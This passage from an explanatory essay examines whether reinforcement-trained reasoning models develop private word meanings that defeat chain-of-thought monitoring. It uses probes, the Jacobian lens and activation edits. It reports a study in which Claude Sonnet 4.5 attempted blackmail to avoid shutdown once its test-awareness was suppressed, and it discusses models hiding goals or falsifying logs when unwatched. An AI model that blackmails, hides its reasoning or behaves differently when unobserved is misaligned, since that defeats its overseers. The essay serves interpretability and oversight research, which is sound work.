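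The researchers conclude that each reinforcement-trained Llama and Gemma run had drifted in its own direction, and they warn that even a model trained on the same data may be an unreliable monitor. But the imitation-trained siblings would write alike because they had all copied the same solutions. The reinforcement-trained siblings had no common text to copy beyond two worked examples in the prompt, so they could easily develop different styles without giving any word a private meaning.

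Each group of siblings read only its own traces, so the readers also differed along with the traces. A low score could therefore come from poor readers, and Qwen's high score may partly reflect how capable its reinforcement-trained runs were. Having every run read both kinds of trace would be more informative. If Llama's reinforcement-trained runs had as much trouble with the imitation-trained traces as with their own, the wording of their own traces would be a poor explanation for that trouble.

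These tests assume that the models used their traces. To check this, Sullivan and Koller gave each model a question with a trace it had written for a different one. They used five such traces per question, all of similar length to the original, so a difference in the amount of computation couldn't explain the result. They measured how much the probability of the original answer fell. The average fall was 0.69 in one of Llama's reinforcement-trained runs and 0.90 in one of Qwen's. The fall was statistically significant in every run, though it averaged only 0.05 in one of Gemma's imitation-trained runs.

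The content of the traces therefore affected the answers, which is evidence that the traces were not just filler. But a trace about sheep that ends with 260 contains the wrong numbers, so it will lead a model away from a grooming bill of $70 whatever its words mean. Researchers could test the words more directly by exchanging everything except the numbers.

### Does more reward require stranger wording?

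The experiments accompany three theorems, all of which depend on how Sullivan and Koller define drift. Let $P$ be the probability that people would write a trace $z$ and answer $y$ for a prompt $x$, and $\pi$ the probability that the model would. The drift on that prompt is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. It is large when the model is very unlikely to write what people would write.

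The first theorem, mentioned in section 1, states that outcome-based reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift. The proof blends the starting model with one that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. As the second model's share grows, drift increases without limit and the reward never falls.

According to the second theorem, imitation can cause only limited drift. Each checkpoint has to predict the worked solutions at least as well as the one before, so it can't make them arbitrarily unlikely. The limit depends on the solutions and the starting model, and could be very high. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular imitation run might drift further than a particular reinforcement run.

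The third theorem, which has the most worrying interpretation, is that allowing more drift always makes a higher reward possible. The researchers take this to suggest that developers can't make frontier models' traces easier to monitor without making the models perform worse.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the definition of drift covers answers as well as traces. The divergence splits into two parts:

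$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part compares the traces. The second compares the answers that people and the model give after the same trace.

Suppose a model writes the same traces as people would, with the same probabilities, so the first part is zero. Suppose also that people get the answer right 90% of the time after such a trace and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. The table shows what happens as the model becomes more accurate than people.

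| Model's accuracy | Drift in traces | Drift in answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 0 | 1.06 |

As accuracy approaches 100%, the total grows without limit, although the traces haven't changed. The theorem is true even if only the model's accuracy drifts.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this is still language drift. They describe a task so hard that human traces usually lead to wrong answers. If a model kept writing such traces but gave correct answers, they infer that the interpretation of the traces must have changed.

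The model might instead ignore the mistaken trace and work out the answer internally. The trace would then be a bad guide to the model's reasoning even though none of its words had a new meaning. Or the model might write a correct argument in plain English that people rarely think of. By this definition, such a trace would count as language drift because people would be unlikely to write it, even though they could read it at face value. The same is true of a new proof in ordinary mathematical English.

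The theorem also doesn't establish how much drift a useful gain in reward would require, and the paper has no experiment on this. R1 performed slightly worse when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. This is more direct evidence that restricting wording can lower performance, although it comes from a single restriction.

### Why a reader may fail

Changed meanings are only one possible reason readers had trouble with the reinforcement-trained traces. In one of Gemma's traces, Amy has made 20 more friends than Lily, who has made 50. The trace correctly gives Amy 70 friends, but then gives "Lily's total friends" as 50 + 50 = 100. A reader who took both statements at face value would add 100 and 70 and guess a total of 170. Gemma instead adds 20 to the 100 and gives the correct answer, 120.

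The calculation works if the 100 stands for twice the number of Lily's friends, so "Lily's total" may have had a meaning a reader wouldn't expect. Or the phrase may have been a mistake that happened to lead to the right answer. Wrong or confused reasoning is hard to predict in any language, and most of the Llama and Gemma traces ended in wrong answers. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy helps, but equally accurate models can still make different kinds of mistakes.

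The order of the steps also affects how easily a reader can guess the answer from a partial trace. In a problem about how many DVDs Billy sold, the imitation-trained Llama starts multiplying in its first line, while the reinforcement-trained one first restates how many customers there were and how many bought one DVD. When both traces are cut off about 60% of the way through, the first contains both subtotals, 3 and 4, but the second contains only the 3. A reader would find it easier to guess the answer, 7, from the first trace, even if every word in both had its public meaning.

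A trace may also leave out steps that the reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had two small models continue partial traces from 12 open reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but it ranked 11th for how often the small models reached the correct answer from its partial traces. Longer traces tended to help more, and GPT-OSS-120B's were fairly short, so it may have skipped steps that a weaker model can't fill in. Some accurate models did write helpful traces. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third for helpfulness.

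Some readers can't follow a trace because they don't know the subject, just as someone who knows no chemistry would struggle with an ordinary chemistry textbook. Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether whole traces were correct. In maths, these judges were more reliable when the traces came from models that ranked high in the continuation test. For graduate-level science questions, that relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They attribute this to the judges' lack of scientific knowledge.

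What a low score means also depends on the comparison. Sullivan and Koller compared reinforcement learning with imitation, not with the same model before training, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning made Llama's traces harder to follow than before.

In another study, reinforcement learning made a model's traces more likely to lead other models to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, used a separate model to remove any explicit statement of the answer from a trace. They then gave the trace to five reasoning models and measured how often they agreed on the answer. The researchers also trained two small models by reinforcement learning on medical calculations and compared their traces before and after.

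| Source of the traces | Agreement between readers | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 39% | 30% → 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25% → 46% | 25% → 44% |

Readers agreed more after the training in both cases, although for the DeepSeek model they weren't right more often. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Reinforcement learning could make a trace easier to follow, and imitating clear worked solutions could make it easier still. Pal and colleagues also started from models that had already learned to reason or follow instructions, and whose reasoning may already have been more readable.

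### What a successful guess shows

If a trace states the answer halfway through and spends the rest checking it, a reader shown the trace up to any later point can copy the answer. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by repeating their ranking with only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals, so early answers don't explain most of the differences between models, though they could still have raised every model's success rate.

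If a reader can predict the answer from a trace without copying it, the words' public meanings are enough to predict the answer, but the words may still mean something else to the model. In its trace about Billy, the reinforcement-trained Llama wrote that "the total number of customers who bought 2 DVDs is 2 × 2 = 4". Only two customers bought two DVDs each, and 4 is the number of DVDs they bought. The trace uses "customers" in the same way for those who bought one DVD. A reader can add 3 and 4 and correctly guess 7 without noticing the error, but a reader who used the trace to count the customers who bought two DVDs would get the wrong number.

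Codes and shifted senses can go undetected in the test in the same way. A reader can follow section 1's coded sentence about the ledger to the right answer without noticing the code. If a trace contains "the watchers may check this, so I should record the true value", a reader will correctly predict that the model records the true value, regardless of what "the watchers" refers to.

Researchers would have to ask readers to predict something that depends on the disputed meaning, such as whether the model would become less careful if told, as in section 6, that the managers never read the log.

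The choice of reader also matters, because language models may share an interpretation that people don't. They learn from similar text, and some learn directly from one another's traces. Pal and colleagues note that a shared bias could make their model readers agree. They also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate how clear the traces seemed. Traces on which the models agreed more tended to get better ratings, but the researchers didn't have to work out the answers.

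### Asking o3 about its own words

An outside reader may miss a private meaning, so a natural next step is to ask the model that wrote the words what they mean. The blogger nostalgebraist, who repeated Jose's test of R1, gave o3 a string of eight words that are common in o3's strange traces, including "marinade", "vantage" and "disclaim", and told it to think about the string until it had figured it out.

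o3 treated the string as a puzzle. It counted the letters in each word, looked for a message in the initials, tried synonyms such as "soak" for "marinade", and shifted letters along the alphabet. At one point it considered that the string might be nonsense, and then it began repeating a phrase made of the same words. It wrote the phrase 14 times, added "(lol)", and went back to the puzzle. Nothing in the trace connected this repetition with the words it was trying to interpret.

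Schoen objected that such experiments don't show whether o3 can use the words while it reasons, because the words appeared in a user's message. They normally occur in o3's reasoning channel, and o3 may treat the two channels very differently. nostalgebraist replied that o3 had produced the strange text while analysing it, so the text and the analysis were in the same channel, and o3 still didn't notice the connection.

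That reply makes the difference between channels a less convincing explanation, but Schoen's main point doesn't depend on that explanation. Using a word and explaining it are separate abilities. Most English speakers put "the" in the right places without being able to state the rule. A model would have even less need to be able to explain a word if the word were a cue that triggered a useful habit.

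Asking what individual words mean may also be a mistake. A forum user counted 114 uses of "marinade" in o3's published traces from a test of whether it would deliberately do badly. Of these, 100 were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". The word may have no separate meaning there, like "kith" in "kith and kin".

The same user tested whether o3 reacts to its odd words by adding "marinade", "disclaim" and others to a request for a sudoku puzzle. o3 didn't comment on them, but it did comment when the user replaced them with words such as "glitch", "quantum" and "syntax". The user suggested that the odd words might be a kind of meaningless padding that shifts the model's internal state.

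When someone else repeated the test with the same replacement words, o3 mentioned only that it wanted a "more glitchy feel". A puzzle is easier to design around glitches than around disclaiming, so o3 may have responded to the topic of the replacements. Models also see a lot of stray text in training and probably learn to ignore it. o3's users see only a summary of its trace, which might omit a comment. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance.

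The second user also tried near-synonyms of the odd words, including "renounce", "sauce" and "visions". According to the summary, o3 took them as a request to renounce references, perhaps meaning that the puzzle should cite no sources. The user had not asked for this. A model can evidently make up a meaning for nonsense, so researchers would have to check even a clear and confident explanation of "marinade".

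OpenAI could avoid the problem of separate channels by stopping o3 just after "the watchers may check this" and adding the prefill "By the watchers I mean". o3 would then complete the explanation inside its own trace. Outsiders can't do this with o3. They can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b themselves, but it doesn't seem to share o3's odd vocabulary. The prefill might also be unlike what o3 normally writes, so researchers should try several wordings. If o3 usually continued with "whoever grades this", they could check that explanation with the replacement test in section 4.

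## What do the activations behind a word reveal?

A model may use "watchers" consistently and still be unable to explain what the word means. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes when it processes the word. If the activations at "watchers" are more like those at "examiner" than those at "guard", the model is probably treating the watchers as graders, however it would define the word.

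### Activations, layers and probes

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers and updates the list in a series of stages called layers. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer an activation. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that an activation at the first layer encodes little more than which token it belongs to. The layers between the first and the last add information, much of it from earlier tokens. The activation at the last layer determines the model's prediction of the next token.

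These models process text from left to right, so the activation at "watchers" in "the watchers may check this" can reflect the prompt and the trace so far, but not the words that follow.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

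Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples. If the activation had only two numbers, 2 and 1, the weights were 1.5 and −1, and the constant were −0.5, the sum would be 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability would be 0.82.

### A probe for "someone is grading this"

To test whether a model uses "watchers" for its grader, researchers first need two sets of sentences that don't contain "watchers". Each sentence in the first set has a word for something that grades the writer, such as "examiner" in "I'll show my working, because the examiner gives marks for it." Each sentence in the second has a word for an observer who grades nothing, such as "guard" in "I'll walk slowly, because the guard is looking this way." Without observers in the second set, the probe could learn to detect observation in general and then classify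 "watchers" as graders even in a story about people watching birds.

The researchers run the model on these sentences and record the activations at "examiner", "guard" and so on. They train one probe per layer, pick the one that does best on held-out sentences, and measure its accuracy on another set. Then they apply this probe, without further training, to "watchers" in the model's traces and in ordinary prose. To compare checkpoints, they would have to train a new probe for each one, because reinforcement learning may change how the model represents graders.

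The percentages in this table are invented.

| Where the activation comes from | Share the probe classifies as graders |
|---|---|
| Words for graders, in new sentences | 92% |
| Words for other observers, in new sentences | 7% |
| "Watchers" in ordinary prose | 9% |
| "Onlookers" in the same prose | 8% |
| "Watchers" in traces | 74% |
| "Onlookers" in the same traces | 31% |

The probe makes mistakes, so 74% is not yet an estimate of how often the model treats the watchers as graders. If it does so in a share $s$ of uses, and the error rates in the first two rows still apply, the probe will classify $0.92s+0.07(1-s)$ of the uses as graders. Setting this equal to 0.74 gives

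$$s=\frac{0.74-0.07}{0.92-0.07}\approx 0.79$$

For ordinary prose, the same calculation gives about 0.02.

Traces may discuss tests more than novels do, so the surrounding text could explain some of this difference. The "onlookers" rows separate the effect of the word from that of its context. For these rows, the researchers replaced "watchers" with "onlookers" in the same passages and read the activation at the new word. In traces, "watchers" scores 43 points higher than "onlookers", while in ordinary prose the gap is one point. A score of 70% for "onlookers" in the traces would have suggested that the model treats almost any observer in those passages as the grader, which would be little evidence about "watchers" in particular. The researchers should also try several other words, since any single replacement might be unusual in that position.

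### What the probe may have learned instead

A probe can be accurate because it has memorised its training words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

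| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on real part-of-speech tags. But the large neural network could memorise random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode parts of speech.

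Selectivity can be hard to interpret because a score on random tags may depend on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although it had seemed highly selective in other tests. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective, at 31.4. They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recover which word is present. It is therefore safest to compare selectivity between probes that use the same activations.

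For the grader probe, researchers could give "examiner", "judge", "guard" and the other training words random labels and see how well a new probe learns them. They should also test the real probe on words for graders that weren't in its training data, such as "adjudicator". "Watchers" wasn't in the training sentences, but "guard" and "lookout" might have been. Because similar words have similar activations, a probe that had memorised these as non-graders could easily classify "watchers" as non-graders too, and so miss a shift in the word's meaning.

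The researchers should also hold out whole topics. If they train the probe on sentences about school exams and driving tests, they can test it on sentences about cooking contests and job appraisals. If its accuracy falls from, say, 92% to 60%, it has mostly learned the vocabulary of exams, and there is little reason to trust it on reasoning traces.

A word's position can also confound a probe's results. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation out of a chain of thought would recover an answer. Copying worked more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the paper compares each probe with one trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes did better in all 50 cases at the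 main layers. The average gap was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The grader probe needs a similar check if graders tend to come up late in traces.

Differences in who wrote the training examples are easy to overlook. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning step was correct, and the best reached about 85% accuracy. The correct steps came from existing datasets, while GPT-4o wrote the incorrect ones, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. In their case studies, though, replacing a correct answer with a synonymous one barely changed the probes' output, while substituting a wrong answer changed it much more. This is some evidence that the probes responded to meaning and not only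 to wording. The same check would suit the grader probe, which should give similar results for "examiner" and "marker" and a different one for "guard".

### Reading an activation as a list of words

A probe can only test a meaning that researchers have already thought of. Gurnee and colleagues developed a method, the Jacobian lens, that doesn't need one. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

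$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at token $t$ would affect the last layer's activation at that token or a later one, $t'$. Averaging it over many tokens in 1,000 ordinary prompts gives $J_\ell$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

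In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens gave "spider" a high score at the middle layers, although the word wasn't in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" part of the activation for the "ant" part, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

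A researcher with access to o3 could apply the lens at "watchers" and see whether the highest-scoring words were more like "grader" and "score" or more like "manager" and "staff". The main difficulty is that the results are words from the model's own vocabulary. If the list contained "aggregator", it wouldn't help, because that word's reference is also in doubt. The basic method also covers only single-token concepts, so it could miss "grading program".

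### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model writes next. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, without naming the language, and set four kinds of task for each. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared among the lens's top results at similar rates across all four kinds of task. They then replaced the "Spanish" part of the activations with the "French" part.

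| Task | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|
| Name the language | The answer changes from Spanish to French |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming an author who wrote in it | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | None: the model carries on in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | None: the model still notices an inserted French sentence |

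The results were similar across eight passages. To continue in Spanish, the model must have used some information about the language, but not the part the lens could read. Similarly, a probe might show that a model represents the watchers as graders even if that part of the activation has no influence on what the model records in a log.

### Changing the activation

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can change the activation and let the model continue. The simplest edit removes the component that lies along one direction. If $v$ is a list of numbers with length 1 that points in the direction associated with graders, the edited activation is

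$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and let $h$ be (2, 1) and $v$ be (0.6, 0.8). Then $h\cdot v$ is 2, and subtracting $2v$ from $h$ gives the edited activation (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $v$. Researchers can also replace the component, as in swapping "spider" for "ant", or steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$.

In a hypothetical experiment, a model's reasoning trace contains "the watchers may check this", and the model then has to record a value it could falsify.

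| Edit | True value recorded |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Remove the grader component at "watchers" | 62% |
| Make a random change of the same size at "watchers" | 79% |
| Remove the grader component at "log" | 78% |

The text is identical in every row, so the fall to 62% can't be due to an unfamiliar replacement word, as it could have been in the synonym test in section 4. The last two rows make it unlikely that an arbitrary edit would have the same effect. The model therefore seems to use the grader component of "watchers".

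The direction might still partly represent something else, such as caution, since people who mention examiners tend to be careful and the direction was learned from such sentences. Removing it would then make the model careless no matter who was watching. To test this, researchers could replace the grader component with one for managers. If telling the model that the managers never read the log made it less careful after the edit but not before, the component would seem to determine whom the model treats as its watchers.

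The edit has to stay in place while the model writes, because the unedited word is still in the text and the model could recompute the grader component from it. Later layers may also restore that component from other parts of the activation. On prompts like the one about the spider, Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the part of a concept that the lens could not read, and the answer still changed 28% of the time. When they also held the readable part at its original value in every layer, the answer changed 6% of the time. Most of the effect had therefore come from later layers carrying the change into the readable part. A removed concept could return in the same way, so an edit at a single layer may have no effect even if the model normally uses the information.

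Gurnee and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an assistant finds out that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model often recognised this as a test. The researchers removed the lens directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words at every token in a range of layers. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs.

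The fall in stated awareness doesn't establish that the model stopped recognizing the test. The lens finds directions that make the model likely to write particular words, so removing the direction for "fake" could stop the model from writing about a test it still recognized. The rise in blackmail is harder to explain as a change in wording alone, and suggests that recognizing the test had influenced the model's behavior. But a generally damaged model might also behave worse, so the result has to be compared with the effect of removing the directions for the same number of unrelated words. The experiment also changed how the model represented the whole situation, whereas learning what "watchers" means would require an edit at that word alone.

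### Edits that break the model

A large edit to a model's activations can put the model into a state that ordinary text would never produce, and researchers can easily mistake the model's confusion for an effect of meaning. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, when they studied the activations just before "wait" in a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

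They used a method that breaks activations down into 32,768 features, which are directions that it finds without labels and of which only a few are active at once. For each feature, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if they switched that feature off:

$$m_j(x)=M(x)-M(x\mid f_j=0)$$

$M(x)$ is the probability that the next token is some form of "wait" after the text $x$, and $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. The researchers kept the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it, then strengthened or weakened each one while the model continued working on a problem about prime numbers.

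Some features changed how the model reasoned, making it start again from the beginning, drift into unrelated facts or move on to its answer, depending on the feature. But when many of the features that promoted "wait" were strengthened, the model soon wrote nothing but "wait wait wait". Weakening them made the word disappear. The researchers' best guess is that these features just make the model write "wait", and it is unclear whether they trigger any particular kind of reasoning. On average, strengthening the promoting features slightly delayed the first "wait", which the researchers attribute to strengthening them too much.

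They then tested four features on 100 maths problems, of which the unedited model had solved 81. They strengthened each feature for only the first 100 tokens, because strengthening it throughout had degraded the text.

| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Median increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Suppresses it | 84% | 28% |
| 744 | Suppresses it | 81% | 39% |
| 25929 | Suppresses it | 79% | 21% |
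| 31748 | Promotes it | 61% | 45% |

The last row could mean that the feature led the model to doubt correct work, or that the edit damaged its reasoning in some way unrelated to "wait". Strengthening unrelated features by the same amount, and trying weaker edits, would help separate these explanations. If a weaker edit changed the model's reasoning while the text stayed fluent, damage would be less likely.

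Removing activations can be inconclusive too. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) zeroed the activations at reasoning steps that seemed influential, then did the same for other steps at matched positions and compared the drops in accuracy. In the 70 cases where the drops differed, zeroing the seemingly influential steps reduced accuracy more in 33 and less in 37, about what chance would produce. The method for choosing steps might have missed the important ones, or zeroing whole activations might have been so disruptive that the choice of step hardly mattered.

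### Reasoning or reasoning-like wording

A feature that is active when a model reasons might respond only to words like "first" and "therefore". He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They looked for features whose activations differed between answering directly and reasoning step by step. With no instruction to reason, strengthening one of these as Llama-3.1-8B wrote its first token raised the model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 24.5% to 73.3%. Ordinary step-by-step prompting gave 79.3%.

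As a control, they told the model to restate the problem step by step with expressions such as "First", "Next" and "Therefore", without doing any calculations. The feature was even less active under this instruction than when the model answered directly. Several differently worded requests for real reasoning activated it strongly. So the feature seems to depend on whether the model is about to work something out, rather than on the connecting words.

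Researchers could run a similar control for "wait" by comparing the activations at that word when a model copies out a finished solution and when it solves the problem itself. If a feature is equally active in both cases, it is more likely to represent the word than any rechecking.

He and colleagues also suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned. Its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although it could still write at length, with responses averaging 479 tokens, up from 421. On difficult science questions its accuracy rose from 18.8% to 21.7%, but this does little to rule out general damage, because 18.8% is already below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The control for wording used a Llama model, so the features that lowered Qwen's accuracy might not have passed it.

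### Do reflections accompany changes in the predicted answer?

A reader who sees "wait, maybe it's C" will usually assume that the model has become less sure of its earlier answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using probes that predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from its activations partway through a trace. A language model labelled each paragraph of reasoning as a reconsideration, a sudden realisation, backtracking or none of these.

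For R1 on general exam questions, a trace counted as high-confidence if the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. The table gives the number of reflections per 100 steps.

| Type of step | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Sudden realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All three | 2.0 | 4.5 |

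Reflections were about twice as common when the probe was less confident, which is some evidence that they accompany real uncertainty. The abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. But the probe was confident throughout 215 of the 522 traces, and if all the traces had the same number of steps, those 215 would contain about 24% of the reflections.

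The timing was less clear. On these questions, R1's reconsiderations were twice as likely within ten steps of a 20-percentage-point shift in the probe's top answer as in stretches without one. The pattern didn't hold for R1 on harder science questions, and for GPT-OSS the reflections tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the window size and threshold. A reader therefore can't take a particular "wait" as a sign that the model's likely answer has just changed.

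The comparison is also correlational. A hard question could make the probe less confident and lead the model to write more reflections without either causing the other. And the labels apply to whole steps, not to individual words such as "wait".

One of R1's traces shows how an ordinary phrase can mislead. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. A reader would probably think that it had not yet found an answer, but the probe had given option B more than 90% from the beginning. The probe's prediction doesn't prove that the model had settled on B, but when Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 early on such questions and made it answer, it often gave the same answer it would eventually reach. The words can still have their ordinary meanings, since people also check options after they have a favourite,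 but the reader would overestimate how much the answer depends on the checking.

### When a probe finds nothing

Boppana and colleagues first tried to predict the answer with linear probes, which read one token at a time, but accuracy was near chance at every layer and position. A probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far, with learned weights, predicted the answer well. If they had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that the activations contained no information about the answer.

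The grader probe could fail for the same reason. The model might compute who the watchers are only at "check", or store the information at the full stop. It might also have stored it earlier, while processing the prompt. Researchers should therefore probe the tokens around "watchers" as well as the word itself. With 40 layers and ten tokens, they would train 400 probes, and about 20 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. They should retest the best ones on new examples.

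The type of information changes from layer to layer. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers and mainly showed the next word in the last few. Information about who the watchers are would be easiest to read in the layers between.

The information may also be in a form that the method can't read. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept some record of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at twenty tokens. Changing the numbers that the lens could read changed this answer but not where the model broke its lines.

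Researchers can learn how much a null result means by testing their method on a model known to hide a goal. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from a biased scoring system and to hide this. The lens's top 25 words included "reward" or "bias" even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but included neither in a comparison model without this training. The logit lens, an older and simpler method, found neither word in the trained model, so someone using only that method would have missed the goal.

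The equivalent for word meaning would be to train an open model to use "watchers" to mean its grader and then apply the probe. If the probe missed the planted meaning, finding nothing in another model would be no evidence that the word had its public meaning. If the probe detected it, finding nothing in another model would be stronger evidence, though a planted meaning might be easier to detect than one that developed gradually.

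### Drifted words and closed models

None of these studies examined a drifted word such as "watchers" in a model trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning. Boppana and colleagues studied models trained that way, but their probes predicted answers, not what a word referred to. Troitskii and colleagues studied a single reasoning word, "wait", but in a model that had learned it by imitating R1. They also examined the activations before the word, which help show why the model writes it. To find out what "wait" means to the model, researchers would have to examine the activations at the word and after it.

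OpenAI hasn't released o3's weights, so outsiders can't record its activations or change them. They could feed o3's published traces to an open model and probe that model instead, but the result would show how the open model interprets "watchers". If the open model had learned only the ordinary meaning, its activations would reflect that meaning even if o3 used the word for its grader. Gurnee and colleagues could run their experiments because Anthropic has access to Claude's activations. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments on the same models, but they can use the lens on open ones.

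OLMo-3 is a better candidate for independent work because its checkpoints are public. Researchers could train a probe on each checkpoint to detect whether the preceding step contains an arithmetic error, and apply it just before "wait". This would test the guess in section 3 that "wait" became a better sign of errors because the model got better at detecting them. If the guess is right, the probe should distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones more accurately at later checkpoints. If the probe's accuracy stayed the same while "wait" became more informative, the model more likely learned to express information about errors that its activations already contained.
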